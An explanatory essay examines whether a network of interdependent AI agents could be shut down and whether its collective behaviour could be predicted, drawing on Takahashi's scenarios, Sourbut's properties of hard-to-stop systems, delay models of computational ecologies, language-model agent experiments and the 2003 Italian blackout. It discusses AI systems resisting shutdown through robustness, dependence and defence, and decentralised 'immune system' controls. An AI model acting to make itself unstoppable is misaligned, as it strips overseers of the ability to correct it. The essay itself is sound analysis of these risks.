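# Ecosystems of interdependent AI agents: whether they could be shut down and whether their collective behaviour could be predicted

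## The argument and what it assumes

The ecosystem scenario is one of several that researchers have described for a world with highly capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI systems work alongside one another and come to rely on each other's results, while people come to rely on all of them. No single system dominates. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN and at Keio University, presented the scenario at a conference in June 2018 and published a revised version in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence that November. An English translation followed in 2023.

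In a single sentence of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) makes two claims about a network of interdependent AI agents. The first is that people could not shut it down, just as they cannot shut down the internet or the power grid, because too much of what they do depends on it. The second is that nobody could predict what the network as a whole would do once the agents or the links between them were complex enough. Most of the paper instead examines which limits of physics, economics and computation would lead to this future and which to others.

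An agent here is software that observes, decides and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Agents are interdependent when each needs the output of others to do its own work. For example, a factory's purchasing agent and forecasting agent are interdependent if the purchasing agent cannot place orders without the forecasts, and the forecasting agent cannot make forecasts without the purchasing records. A thousand customer-service agents that each answer a separate customer are not interdependent. Collective behaviour is what a network of agents does as a whole, such as a price path, a blackout or a convention they all come to share.

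### Four futures

Takahashi sorts the long-run possibilities into four scenarios. In the singleton scenario, one agent keeps improving itself until it has a "decisive strategic advantage". The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it to mean a lead large enough to dominate the world. Takahashi defines it more narrowly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move opponents could make. In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors halt the agents before any of them reaches it. A singleton could still appear later if the balance of power shifts. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without instructions from people.

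The ecosystem scenario lies between the last two. Machines become autonomous, but their performance reaches a limit before any of them can gain a decisive advantage. The result is a network of agents that need one another.

The four scenarios are less distinct than their names suggest. Takahashi allows for ecosystems of sub-human, human-level and superhuman agents, and he notes that the multipolar scenario could be treated as the superhuman kind, with the possibility of a singleton added. The ecosystem scenario does not require superintelligence, since agents of quite ordinary ability would be enough if they act on their own and enough depends on them. Existing systems can therefore count as evidence for or against the argument.

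### Why no single agent would win

Takahashi lists six constraints that determine which future arrives: limits on autonomy, an agent's ability to redesign itself, the energy efficiency of computing, the renewal of hardware, the advantage one agent can gain over others, and how far an agent can spread out in space. Three of these constraints do the most to produce an ecosystem.

Autonomy separates the ecosystem scenario from the upper-bound one. Takahashi finds nothing in physics that would prevent a machine from going through the whole cycle of perceiving, judging and acting without a person telling it what to do. If the connections in a human brain produce human abilities, a system that carries out the same computation should have those abilities too. He leaves open what it would cost to build such a system.

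Takahashi doubts that one agent would defeat the rest, mainly because of the constraint on relative advantage. When agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, the winner is the one that predicts the others' actions soonest, and the computation required for prediction grows quickly. Suppose that each additional variable in a forecast doubles the work. An agent with a thousand times the computing power of its rivals can then handle only about ten more variables, since two to the tenth power is about a thousand. Takahashi concludes that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains, and that an agent would need superiority on an exponential scale to be sure of its position.

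That step is too quick, because he says that many problems need polynomial or exponential amounts of computation, and the lead is logarithmic only for the exponential ones. If the work grows with the cube of the number of variables, a computer a thousand times as powerful as its rivals can handle ten times as many variables. How far ahead one agent could get depends on which kind of problem decides the contest, and he does not settle that.

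Locality means that an agent's sensors and processors are in particular places, and no signal between them can travel faster than light. Even at that speed, a signal needs about 130 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth and back, longer than the roughly 100 milliseconds that Takahashi gives for the response time of a human brain. An agent that spanned the planet and pooled all its information before each decision would therefore react slowly. It could station copies of itself around the world instead, but the copies would have to stay in agreement, and two results from computer science limit how well they can. The CAP theorem says that a network keeping copies of the same data can guarantee at most two of three properties: that all copies agree, that every request gets an answer, and that the system survives a break in its own links. The other result is that a single failed process can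 prevent a group from reaching agreement in finite time. Takahashi grants that in practice waiting often gets round both difficulties, but an agent in a race with others has little time to wait.

He also allows that an agent might gain an advantage by luck and make it decisive before the others catch up, which would lead to a singleton after all. This looks unlikely if, as he assumes at the start of the paper, inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and temporary imbalances of power even out. Someone who thinks a leading developer could keep its methods secret for long enough has much less reason to expect an ecosystem.

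### From useful automation to mutual dependence

Ruling out a singleton does not establish interdependence, because many strong agents could exist side by side without needing one another. Takahashi gives an economic argument for interdependence. Once machines with advanced autonomy exist, he expects them to spread into virtually every domain of society, because the gain from automating tasks is so large. If an automated machine's usefulness is measured by how long it can run without human direction, builders will keep extending that time as long as the costs are reasonable. Many human activities already run on computer networks, so people would come to depend on autonomous agents fairly soon. The agents would also come to depend on one another.

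In this account, nobody decides to create an ecosystem. Firms and households each make sensible purchases, and dependence accumulates as a result. This is easy to believe of people's dependence on machines, since it has happened with one technology after another. The claim that agents depend on each other is much less well supported, because Takahashi asserts it without giving a mechanism. Division of labour is a plausible one, since it may be cheaper for an agent to call on a specialist than to do everything itself. But it could also prove more economical to use a few general-purpose agents that do whole jobs alone and have little need for others. Observation would be needed to establish whether agents in use today depend on each other or merely interact.

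### Older versions of the argument

Takahashi cites Hiroshi Yamakawa for the ecosystem scenario. Yamakawa was then director of the Dwango AI Laboratory in Tokyo and chairperson of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes AI modelled on the brain. Takahashi was the initiative's co-representative. The source is an interview that Yamakawa gave on 5 April 2017 to the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Full Transcript* (2017) contains a short statement, which Yamakawa dated July 2015, describing an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents". Augmented humans and various public AIs would together make up society. This society would be too complex and vast for any human to understand completely, but people could still control its basic directions.

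Takahashi's scenario differs in two respects from the society Yamakawa describes in the interview. Yamakawa does not say that the ecosystem could not be shut down, and he reports that at a government symposium in Tokyo in March 2017 he suggested a network kill-switch to limit the autonomy of AI in the cloud. The claim about shutdown thus seems to be Takahashi's own addition. The transcript also places Yamakawa's society "under the purview of a superintelligence", which is hard to reconcile with a network that nobody dominates. In the shortened version of the interview, Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), superintelligence gives only "support".

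The claim about shutdown has a longer history outside Japan. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay by the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski argued that people could come to depend on machines without deliberately handing them power and without the machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make. By then people could not switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

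Takahashi's argument closely resembles Kaczynski's passage, though Takahashi does not cite Kaczynski or Joy and nothing shows that he drew on them. Kaczynski also describes a gradual drift into dependence, and he says that one cannot guess how machines left to make all their own decisions would behave. But he wrote of vast, highly organised systems of machines that do everything better than people, whereas Takahashi describes a network of agents that nobody organises and that need not be superhuman. Joy came closer to describing such a network in his own remark that changes to a system with many interacting parts "will cascade in ways that are difficult to predict".

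### Three obstacles to a shutdown

"Cannot be shut down" might mean that an operator has no means of stopping the system, has the means but finds the consequences of using them unbearable, or has no right to use them. Any one of these can be true without the others.

*No single switch* means that the system runs in many places, so stopping one part does not stop the rest. *Cost of stopping* means that people rely on the system, so stopping it itself causes harm. *Authority to stop* is an obstacle when nobody has the recognised power to order a shutdown, or when those who have it disagree.

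Takahashi writes that the internet and the power grid are hard to turn off because human activities depend heavily on them, and that an ecosystem of agents would be the same. This analogy supports a weaker claim than "cannot", because it concerns only the harm that stopping would do. Great harm would be a reason not to stop the ecosystem, but if letting it run would do more harm, people would have reason to stop it anyway. Whether they succeeded would depend on the switches and on who controlled them. A sudden, total stop may do enormous harm, while stopping in stages or stopping only one part may be bearable, and operators of grids and networks do shut down parts of them. In his abstract, Takahashi uses the more careful phrase "virtually unstoppable".

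British foreign-office officials once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether one could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He wrote up his answer in *Can’t we just unplug it?*, which gives a fuller list of six properties that make a system hard to turn off. He focused on the mechanics and set aside any motives an AI might have for resisting.

| Property | Meaning | An example | Nearest obstacle |
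|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods | None |
| Imperceptibility | People fail to notice the gain in power, or the harm, in time | Coups that involve treachery | None |
| Robustness | Spare parts keep the system running when one part stops | The internet | No single switch |
| Dependence | Stopping the system damages other things that people value | Large banks | Cost of stopping; authority to stop |
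| Defence | The system acts against those who try to stop it | Militaries | Authority to stop, where the defence is legal |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself, spreads or grows | Invasive species | No single switch |

Rapidity and imperceptibility do not match any of the three obstacles because they concern the time before anyone attempts a shutdown. They bear on prediction, since a switch is of little use to someone who learns too late that it was needed. Defence plays no part in Takahashi's argument, because his network would be hard to stop even if no agent in it resisted.

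Sourbut points out, as Takahashi does not, that anyone who values what a shutdown would damage has a reason to oppose it. Dependence therefore makes a shutdown more harmful and also divides the people who would have to agree to it. This is why he asks who the "we" is that intends to pull the plug, though he admits that he does not take the question far. He expects dependence to create the earliest pressure against unplugging AI systems, perhaps as much through emotional attachment as through economic need. The practical advice that follows is to avoid relying on unproven systems, or to plan in advance how to relieve the damage if one has to be shut down. He thinks any one of the six properties can be enough to make a system hard to stop. He offers no remedy for robustness, which engineers build in on purpose because they consider a single point of failure bad design.

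### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The claim about prediction is less precise. Takahashi writes that the overall behaviour will be unpredictable if the agents, or the network of their dependencies, are "complex to a certain degree". He gives neither a measure of complexity nor a threshold beyond which the behaviour of the whole changes abruptly. This makes the claim difficult to refute, because he can respond to any example of a predictable network by saying that it was not complex enough. Testing the claim would require a measurable quantity, such as the number of links or the delay in a response, and a value at which forecasts begin to fail.

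The kind of failure also matters. Sometimes an outcome surprises everyone because nobody examined the available information. An engineer who had traced the connections beforehand could have seen the danger. Such a surprise is a failure by the forecasters, and better analysis would have prevented it.

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but it is so sensitive to small differences that nobody can forecast its exact course for long. Suppose an error in measuring the starting state doubles at every step. A forecaster who begins with an error of one part in a million can no longer predict the system's state after about twenty steps, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only another twenty. Takahashi applies the same arithmetic to agents trying to out-predict one another. Some forecasts are still possible, though. Meteorologists can say which months of next year are likely to be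 wet, even though they cannot say whether it will rain on a given day.

The remaining sense concerns single-agent tests, in which an evaluator examines one agent alone and infers from the result how it will behave in a group. The inference can fail even when the test was sound and the system is not chaotic, because some behaviour arises only when agents respond to one another. Sourbut expects this difficulty with AI. He notes that systems with feedback are notoriously hard to predict even when their components are fairly well understood, so verifying each component may leave a substantial problem unsolved. In this case evaluators can at least test the agents together, although a test group may be smaller than the real network or differ from it in other ways.

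Takahashi's wording fits the last two senses better than the first, because he attributes unpredictability to the system's complexity and not to anyone's carelessness. He supports this with Yamakawa's remark that no human could completely understand such a system, but a system's behaviour can be predictable even if no one completely understands it. Probably no one person understands every part of an airliner, yet airlines can predict flight times well enough to publish timetables. Yamakawa thought that people could steer an ecosystem they did not fully understand, which requires them to predict at least the broad effects of their steering.

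### A danger or the best outcome

Yamakawa presented his ecosystem as a desirable future. In the same interview he said the greatest risk of advanced AI was an increase in the number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity, and that the risk would rise further if AIs became decision-makers themselves. He suggested calculating a "half-life" for humankind from the number of such actors and the share of them likely to use that power. In the simplest version, if each of N actors independently has a small chance p of doing so each year, the half-life is about 0.69/(Np) years. With ten million actors, a number he used, and a chance of one in a billion each, chosen here only for illustration, the half-life is about 70 years. With a hundred million actors it is about seven. Yamakawa warned that the calculation becomes very complicated once it includes people who would try to prevent the act.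 Even the simple version shows a tension in his position, because an ecosystem of autonomous agents adds decision-makers, and N would grow if some of them gained the power to destroy humanity.

In his later work, he tries to deal with this. In 2019 he described a society of distributed agents in which conflicts were bound to arise, and proposed that the agents arbitrate one another's disputes and suspend or temporarily shut down any whose goals looked dangerous. By July 2025 he was presenting an "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto", which starts from the premise that humanity cannot fully control AI, whereas he had earlier expected control over its basic directions. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, an account of a public discussion in Tokyo, records his warning of an "Agent Chain Reaction", in which interactions among agents set off unforeseen cascades (failures or actions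 that spread because each affected part changes the conditions for the next). In the same discussion, Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the AI company bitgrit, compared it to a pandemic that would move much faster than people can.

Yamakawa's remedy is an "AI immune system", a global and decentralised arrangement that would detect harmful AI activity and isolate it or shut it down. The panel wanted its simplest defences to work like reflexes, triggering a shutdown within ten seconds when, for example, an agent consumed resources abnormally. This would make up for the lack of a single off switch by providing many small ones, but it does less to settle who has the authority to use them. Saginawa asked how a society of AIs with diverse beliefs should judge what counts as a deviation. Yamakawa replied that disputes about facts should converge as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need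 rules that let different value systems coexist. The panel also raised the difficulty of controlling systems developed abroad. For situations where a physical shutdown is difficult, the AI-safety researcher Yusuke Hayashi proposed influencing the agents' beliefs instead, much as an election campaign tries to influence voters. If the immune system itself consists of many distributed programs on which everyone's safety depends, it will be about as hard to shut down as the network it protects.

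Misaki Inoue, an independent researcher, is more hopeful. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) sorts AI futures as Aristotle sorted political regimes, by how many rule and for whose benefit. A singleton is the rule of one, and could be a philosopher king or a tyrant. Competing superpowers, each with its own AI, are the rule of a few and will most likely serve their own interests. The ecosystem is the rule of many, and Inoue calls it "arguably the most desirable and promising pathway" of the three because its members depend on one another. Inoue argues that agents with almost any goal would have reason to keep the network stable, since its collapse would threaten their goals, and that human interests would carry at least some weight in a network where AIs, people and companies complement each other.

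Inoue also says that agents might prefer quick gains to long-term stability, exhaust a shared resource, or pass errors along until many of them fail together. The first two risks weaken the argument more than Inoue allows. All the agents may benefit from a stable network, but one agent among thousands can take quick gains and leave the others to keep the network stable, just as people overfish a sea they all need. A stable network could also be bad for people. Inoue expects the ecosystem to be as robust as a natural one, which would make a network that had settled into harmful behaviour very hard to stop.

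Much then depends on how far the agents need people. At present they need people to design and make their chips, maintain the buildings that house them, and staff the power stations that supply their electricity. This gives the agents a reason to keep human society in working order, if they reason as Inoue expects. It also gives people a way to stop the agents that does not depend on the software, though perhaps a blunt one, since the same electricity may supply hospitals. This dependence may not last. On Takahashi's own account, the useful machine is the one that can go longest without human direction, and the same economic pressure applies to running power stations and repairing data centres. As agents take over that work, they will need people less, and people will rely on them more.

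## A mathematical model: simple agents that share resources

Takahashi's claim about prediction lacks a measurable threshold, but an older model provides one for a simple case. In 1988 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, described what happens when many programs compete for the same computing resources, and in 1989 they published a fuller account with Jeffrey Kephart. They called such a group of programs a computational ecology or computational ecosystem. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, defines it as a large distributed system in which autonomous agents make choices at different times, using local information that can be uncertain and out of date.

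These agents affect each other only through how crowded each resource is. None of them needs another's output, so they are not interdependent in the sense the ecosystem scenario requires. The model therefore tests whether collective behaviour can become unpredictable under a weaker assumption than Takahashi's. It has no bearing on whether people could shut the agents down.

### The equation

Suppose that many programs each use one of two servers, A and B. From time to time a program reads a report of how busy the servers are and picks the one that looks better. By then the report is already old. The share of programs on server A changes according to

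df/dt = a × [r(f(t − T)) − f(t)]

where

- f(t) is the share of agents using server A at time t, and df/dt is the speed at which that share changes;
- a is the rate at which each agent reviews its choice, so that a = 1 means one review per unit of time on average, at random moments;
- T is the delay, the age of the information when an agent acts on it;
- r is the probability that an agent reviewing its choice prefers server A, given the share it believes to be there.

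In any short interval, a few agents review their choice. Of these, a fraction f were already using A and a fraction r now pick it, so the share of agents using A grows when r is larger than f and shrinks when r is smaller.

The preference r depends on what each server is worth to its users and on how well the agents can judge this. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write the two payoffs as G and assume that agents misjudge each of them by a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The chance that A looks better than B is then

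r = ½ × [1 + erf((G_A − G_B) / 2σ)]

where erf, the error function, is a standard function in statistics that runs from −1 to 1. If the servers are equally good, r is one half. If A is slightly better, agents with a small σ nearly all choose A, while agents with a large σ remain almost evenly divided.

When information is perfect and immediate, the agents divide between the two servers so that both give the same payoff and no agent gains by switching. The equation leaves out the random fluctuations that arise with a finite number of agents, which shrink as the population grows. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), the 1989 paper showed that simulations of the agents match the equation.

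### How much delay the agents can tolerate

At equilibrium the share on A equals the preference for A, so arrivals and departures balance. Let x be a small departure from that share, and let s be the slope with which r falls there: if the reported share rises by one percentage point, the preference for A falls by s points. For small x the equation becomes

dx/dt = −a × [x(t) + s × x(t − T)]

Both terms push the share back towards equilibrium while the information is up to date. Once it is out of date, the second term can push the share away from equilibrium, since agents may still be leaving A because of a crowd that has already gone.

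Whether the departure dies out depends on solutions of the form e^(λt), which satisfy the equation if

λ + a + a × s × e^(−λT) = 0

Youssefmir and Huberman use a more general version of this condition, for agents with several different delays. The system settles if every solution λ has a negative real part. With no delay, λ is −a(1 + s), so it always settles. As the delay grows, stability can end only where some λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, which describes a swing that neither grows nor fades. Putting iω into the condition and separating its real and imaginary parts gives

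cos(ωT) = −1/s and sin(ωT) = ω/(a × s)

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to one, so ω = a√(s² − 1). If s is below 1 there is no such ω, and the agents settle however old their information is. If s is above 1, the swings begin at

T = arccos(−1/s) / (a√(s² − 1))

The table gives some values for a = 1, so that the unit of time is the average interval between one agent's reviews.

| Slope s | Delay at which swings begin | Length of one swing at that point |
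|---|---|---|
| below 1 | never | none |
| 1.1 | 5.92 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Agents that respond more sharply to differences thus tolerate less delay. If they review their choices every ten minutes on average and s is 5, they will start swinging between the servers when reports are more than about 3.6 minutes old. When the swings begin, each lasts between two and four times the delay, so an engineer who knows the delay can estimate the length of a swing in advance.

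The formula includes neither the number of agents nor any measure of their complexity. A few thousand simple agents with stale information may fail to settle, even though a million equally simple ones with fresh information will. This counts against Takahashi's suggestion that unpredictability begins at a certain degree of complexity, at least as a general rule. In this model, tests of a single agent can also help predict the group's behaviour. An evaluator could measure r and its slope by showing one agent many different reports of how busy the servers are and recording its choices. If the other agents are like this one and respond in the same way in a group, that slope, the review rate and the delay are enough to predict whether the population will settle.

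### From regular swings to chaos

A steady swing is easy to forecast, so the threshold alone does not make the population unpredictable. To get chaos, Huberman and his colleagues needed long delays and a particular kind of payoff. Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate it with

G_A = 4 + 7f_A − 5.333f_A² and G_B = 7 − 3f_B

where f_A and f_B are the shares of agents on each server, a = 1 and σ = 0.25. Server B simply gets worse as it fills up. Server A improves until about two-thirds of the agents use it and only then deteriorates, as a server might if its users stored results that others could reuse. Both servers pay 6.25 when three-quarters of the agents are on A, and no other division gives a higher average payoff. Because the agents make small errors, they balance at about 70 per cent instead. The slope there is about 3.4, which puts the threshold at a delay of about 0.57.

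If the delay is long enough, nearly all the agents act on one report before the next reaches them. When a report shows that A is empty, both servers are worth 4, so the agents divide evenly. When they learn that half of them are on A, A looks clearly better (6.17 against 5.5), and about 97 per cent choose it. When they learn of that, B looks far better, and almost everyone leaves A, which is then nearly empty again.

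That three-step pattern is a simplification. In the full equation, the agents review their choices at different times, so the stages overlap and small differences in timing affect later rounds. Youssefmir and Huberman describe the behaviour as "quite chaotic" when nearly all the agents act on information with a delay of 5, almost nine times the threshold.

The rise and fall in server A's value is essential to the chaos. Mathematicians have since proved that an equation of this type, with a single delay, cannot become chaotic if r only falls as A fills up, so agents that merely crowd one another can at worst end up in regular swings. Even in the chaotic cases the rule is simple and fixed, which fits a broader finding by the ecologist Robert May, whose *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (1976) reviewed elementary one-variable equations that can produce a stable value,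 repeating cycles or apparently random fluctuations.

### What can still be forecast

Short-range forecasts of a chaotic population remain possible, as Hastings notes in *Chaos in ecology* (1993), but the delay makes even these harder. A forecast requires the share of agents on A at every moment in the last interval T, not just the current share, because the agents have yet to act on those values.

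Ranges and averages can still be predicted. With the payoffs above, the preference for A never exceeds about 98 per cent, so the share on A cannot stay above that level. Over a long run, the average share must equal the average preference, because otherwise the share would keep rising or falling without end. The average payoff at any moment lies between 4, when everyone is on B, and 6.25. An operator who kept records for long enough could estimate how much capacity the swings waste and how often each server becomes overloaded, but could not predict which server would be overloaded at noon on a particular day next month.

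That is enough for many purposes. A company can use the averages alone to decide how many servers to buy. But averages are much less useful to someone who must know whether a particular surge will coincide with an emergency, and a single collapse may matter more than any average if the system does not recover from it.

In the model, fresher reports or less frequent reviews would help prevent the swings. Less precise judgement would also help. If σ rises from 0.25 to 1 in the example, the slope falls to about 0.7 and the agents settle however long the delay is, while the average payoff at equilibrium drops only slightly, from about 6.23 to 6.13. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports the same effect for a different problem, in which members of a group decide whether to cooperate. For the agents it calls opportunistic, long delays and low uncertainty destabilise the group, and more uncertainty or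 more diversity can stabilise it regardless of the delay.

### Hogg and Huberman's remedy

Uniform agents contribute to the instability because they all make the same mistake at the same time. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman replaced them with agents that could adopt different strategies, and rewarded the strategies that worked. A strategy might be to consistently prefer one server or to use information of a certain age. From time to time, each agent chooses a strategy again, with a probability equal to the share of the population's total payoff earned by the agents using that strategy. Effective strategies therefore spread, even though no agent knows which is best or sees the state of the whole system. This procedure turned a chaotic population into a stable one.

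Using older information can help because if some agents respond to the last peak while others respond to the last trough, their movements partly cancel out. Suppose a share p of the agents have current information and the rest have delayed information. The same stability condition shows that the population settles for every delay if p is at least (s − 1)/(2s). This threshold is 40 per cent for s = 5, and it stays below half however sharply the agents respond.

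Youssefmir and Huberman reproduced the remedy with the payoffs given above and 100 strategies, with delays spread evenly from 5 to 45. At the start, 99 per cent of the agents used the shortest delay. The population's behaviour was chaotic at first, then settled without a central controller.

Diversity can worsen performance. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares two ways of adding it. Giving agents different fixed preferences between the resources shifts the point where the population balances, which guarantees worse performance when the number of agents is infinite. If agents instead face different penalties for switching, the balance point stays the same, and under certain conditions payoffs are close to the best possible.

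The equilibrium is also less secure than the 1991 result suggests. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents instead of solving the equations for averages, sudden bursts of activity interrupted it. Once the population has settled, every delay brings the same reward, so no strategy has an advantage. The mix of strategies then drifts at random until it can no longer keep the population stable. The swings return, some strategies again bring more reward than others, and agents switch to them until the mix is stable again.

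Larger populations have fewer bursts, but the reduction is smaller than the usual statistics of large numbers would imply. In a simpler simulation with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, frequent changes of strategy made the bursts more common but shorter. An operator could therefore choose between many short bursts and fewer long ones, but could not predict when the next would come. Youssefmir and Huberman suggest that a similar process may cause the bursts of volatility in share prices and exchange rates, many of which now reflect the decisions of trading programs. They add that outside shocks may be the cause when inflation is high.

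A long quiet period is thus weak evidence that a population of agents will stay quiet. In *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies*, Ceccatto and Huberman (1989) concluded that open computational systems can get stuck in an inferior arrangement for so long that it is effectively stable. A change to the best arrangement is rare, but extremely fast when it happens. Someone who had watched only the stable period would have had little reason to expect the change.

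### Tests with language models

The agents in these equations follow one fixed rule, whereas an agent built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can reason about what the others will do. Reasoning does not obviously solve the problem. In the El Farol bar problem, people enjoy going out only if the bar is not crowded, and they all decide at once. A forecast they all share turns out wrong, however intelligently they made it, because if everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar is full.

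In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents competed for a limited resource of this kind and coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs. This agrees with the model's general result that more capable agents need not make the system more orderly. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang had earlier found that simple adaptive agents can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated.

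*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Hogg and Huberman, whose 1991 remedy combined diversity and reward. Each agent decided at every step whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing the resource's capacity or the number of other agents. The experimenters could separately vary the mix of language models, the agents' learning from rewards, the formation of groups they call tribes, and the scarcity of the resource. When the resource was scarce, a more diverse mix of models made overload worse, and so did individual learning from rewards, while tribes reduced it.

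The conflict is partly about the definition of stability. Hogg and Huberman wanted the population to stop swinging, but a population can stop swinging and still be permanently overloaded. Their agents differed in their delays and preferences, and a mixture of language models may not differ in either. Different models could still make the same choice at the same moment, particularly if they learned from similar text. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that mixing models from several companies will be enough to make the population stable.

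*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) places the agents in a space and lets them talk to one another, which gives them a way to coordinate that the equation lacks. This could also make them more alike if they settle on shared conventions. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) is closer to the original assumptions. Its agents bid for shares of a resource with fixed capacity. They base each bid on totals from earlier rounds and don't know how many rivals they have. According to the theory of that game, selfish bidders achieve at least three-quarters of the best possible total value.

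Renewable resources such as fishing grounds raise a separate problem, because overuse today leaves less for later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve such a resource. That failure has little bearing on the delay threshold, because crowding on a server ends when the agents leave.

A direct test of the threshold would lengthen only the delay and keep the language models, the payoffs and the review rate fixed. Delay is not one of the four variables in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. The experimenter would first measure the slope s from individual agents, calculate the delay at which swings should begin, and then check whether the group began to swing at that delay. If swings began at a much shorter or longer delay, the agents would be responding to one another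 in ways that measuring them individually had missed.

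## The power grid: blackouts that spread through linked networks

The parts of a power grid depend on one another, unlike the programs in Huberman and Hogg's model, which only crowd one another. Power stations need lines to carry their output and control centres to direct them, and the control centres run on electricity. The grid is also one of the two systems that Takahashi says people cannot turn off. Engineers have studied its failures closely enough to test both of his claims.

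### How Italy lost its power in 2003

In the early hours of 28 September 2003, mainland Italy and Sicily lost power, except for one small area in the south. The official account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

A grid must match generation to consumption at every moment. When consumption is higher, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

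At three in the morning Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, much of it through Switzerland. At 03:01 a heavily loaded Swiss line sagged, and current jumped from it to a tree. Protective equipment disconnected the line, and its load shifted at once to other lines. One of them, the San Bernardino line, then carried about 110 per cent of its rated load, which it could do for roughly 15 minutes before it too sagged dangerously. The Swiss operators tried to reconnect the first line, but a safety device prevented them because the voltages at its two ends were too far out of phase.

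At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, phoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to import 300 megawatts (MW) less. GRTN had done so by 03:21, but the reduction was too small. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line also discharged into a tree. The remaining lines could not carry the extra load, and within about 12 seconds protective devices had cut Italy off from the rest of Europe.

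Italy was now short of about 6,600 MW. Automatic relays disconnected pumps and customers that were using about 10,900 MW, which would have been more than enough if the power stations had kept running. But the voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during those 12 seconds, and generators across the country began to disconnect for various reasons. Some gas turbines, for example, overheated because they were raising their output while the falling frequency reduced the flow of air through them. These failures cost Italy another 7,500 MW, and two and a half minutes after the separation the frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, the point at which the remaining generators disconnected.

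ETRANS had predicted the first half of this sequence. Its calculations showed that losing the first line would overload the second, and its operator's checklist included calling GRTN to ask it to switch off the pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs at night. Those pumps were using about 3,500 MW, and GRTN could have stopped them within about five minutes. UCTE concluded that this would have made the system secure again, but the operators did not realise how little time they had.

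The collapse after the separation is harder to classify. UCTE maintains that nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge of the time. Its members ran the grid and had an interest in that conclusion, but an earlier separation supports it. In May 1993 most of Italy was also cut off, with a shortage of 4,100 MW, and the automatic disconnections stabilised the frequency at 48.8 hertz.

A partial shutdown would probably have saved the whole system, but ETRANS, which saw the need for it, had no authority to order the Italian pumps to stop. It could only ask, under a customary practice that no formal agreement covered. ETRANS and the Italian operator later disagreed about whether ETRANS had mentioned the failed line on the telephone, and the Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed the Italians for reacting too slowly.

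### Two networks that each need the other

The Italian blackout became a standard example in the theory of linked networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) uses it to illustrate a model of two networks. One network consists of power stations and the other of the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer for control, and that computer depends on the station for electricity. A node (a station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main cluster of working nodes in its own network.

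Suppose a storm destroys some of the stations. The computers they supplied go down too. Some undamaged stations lose their connection to the main cluster, so they and their computers also stop. Losing those computers isolates other computers, whose stations then stop. Failures pass back and forth until the remaining stations are all connected to one another and so are their computers, or until nothing is left.

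For two large random networks, the share of nodes still working at the end, P, satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

where p is the share that survived the initial damage and k is the mean number of links per node within each network. The term e^(−kP) is the probability that a node has no link to the main cluster. A node must survive the damage and be connected in both networks, hence the square. For a single network the formula is the same without the square.

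P = 0 always satisfies the equation. A non-zero solution first appears where the two sides are equal and have the same slope in P. With f = e^(−kP), equal slopes mean that 2kp × f(1 − f) = 1, and solving this together with the original equation gives f ≈ 0.285 and p = 2.4554/k. If the share left is smaller than this value of p, both networks collapse completely. A single network holds together down to p = 1/k.

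If each node has four links on average, the linked pair therefore collapses after losing about 39 per cent of its nodes, while a single network collapses after losing 75 per cent. The single network fails gradually. When 70 per cent of its nodes are gone, about 9 per cent of the original nodes still form a connected cluster. In the linked pair, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and slightly more damage causes all of them to fail.

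The table shows two cascades in the model, with four links per node. Each stage is one round of failures in one of the two networks.

| Stage | Nodes working after a 35% loss | Nodes working after a 40% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial damage | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
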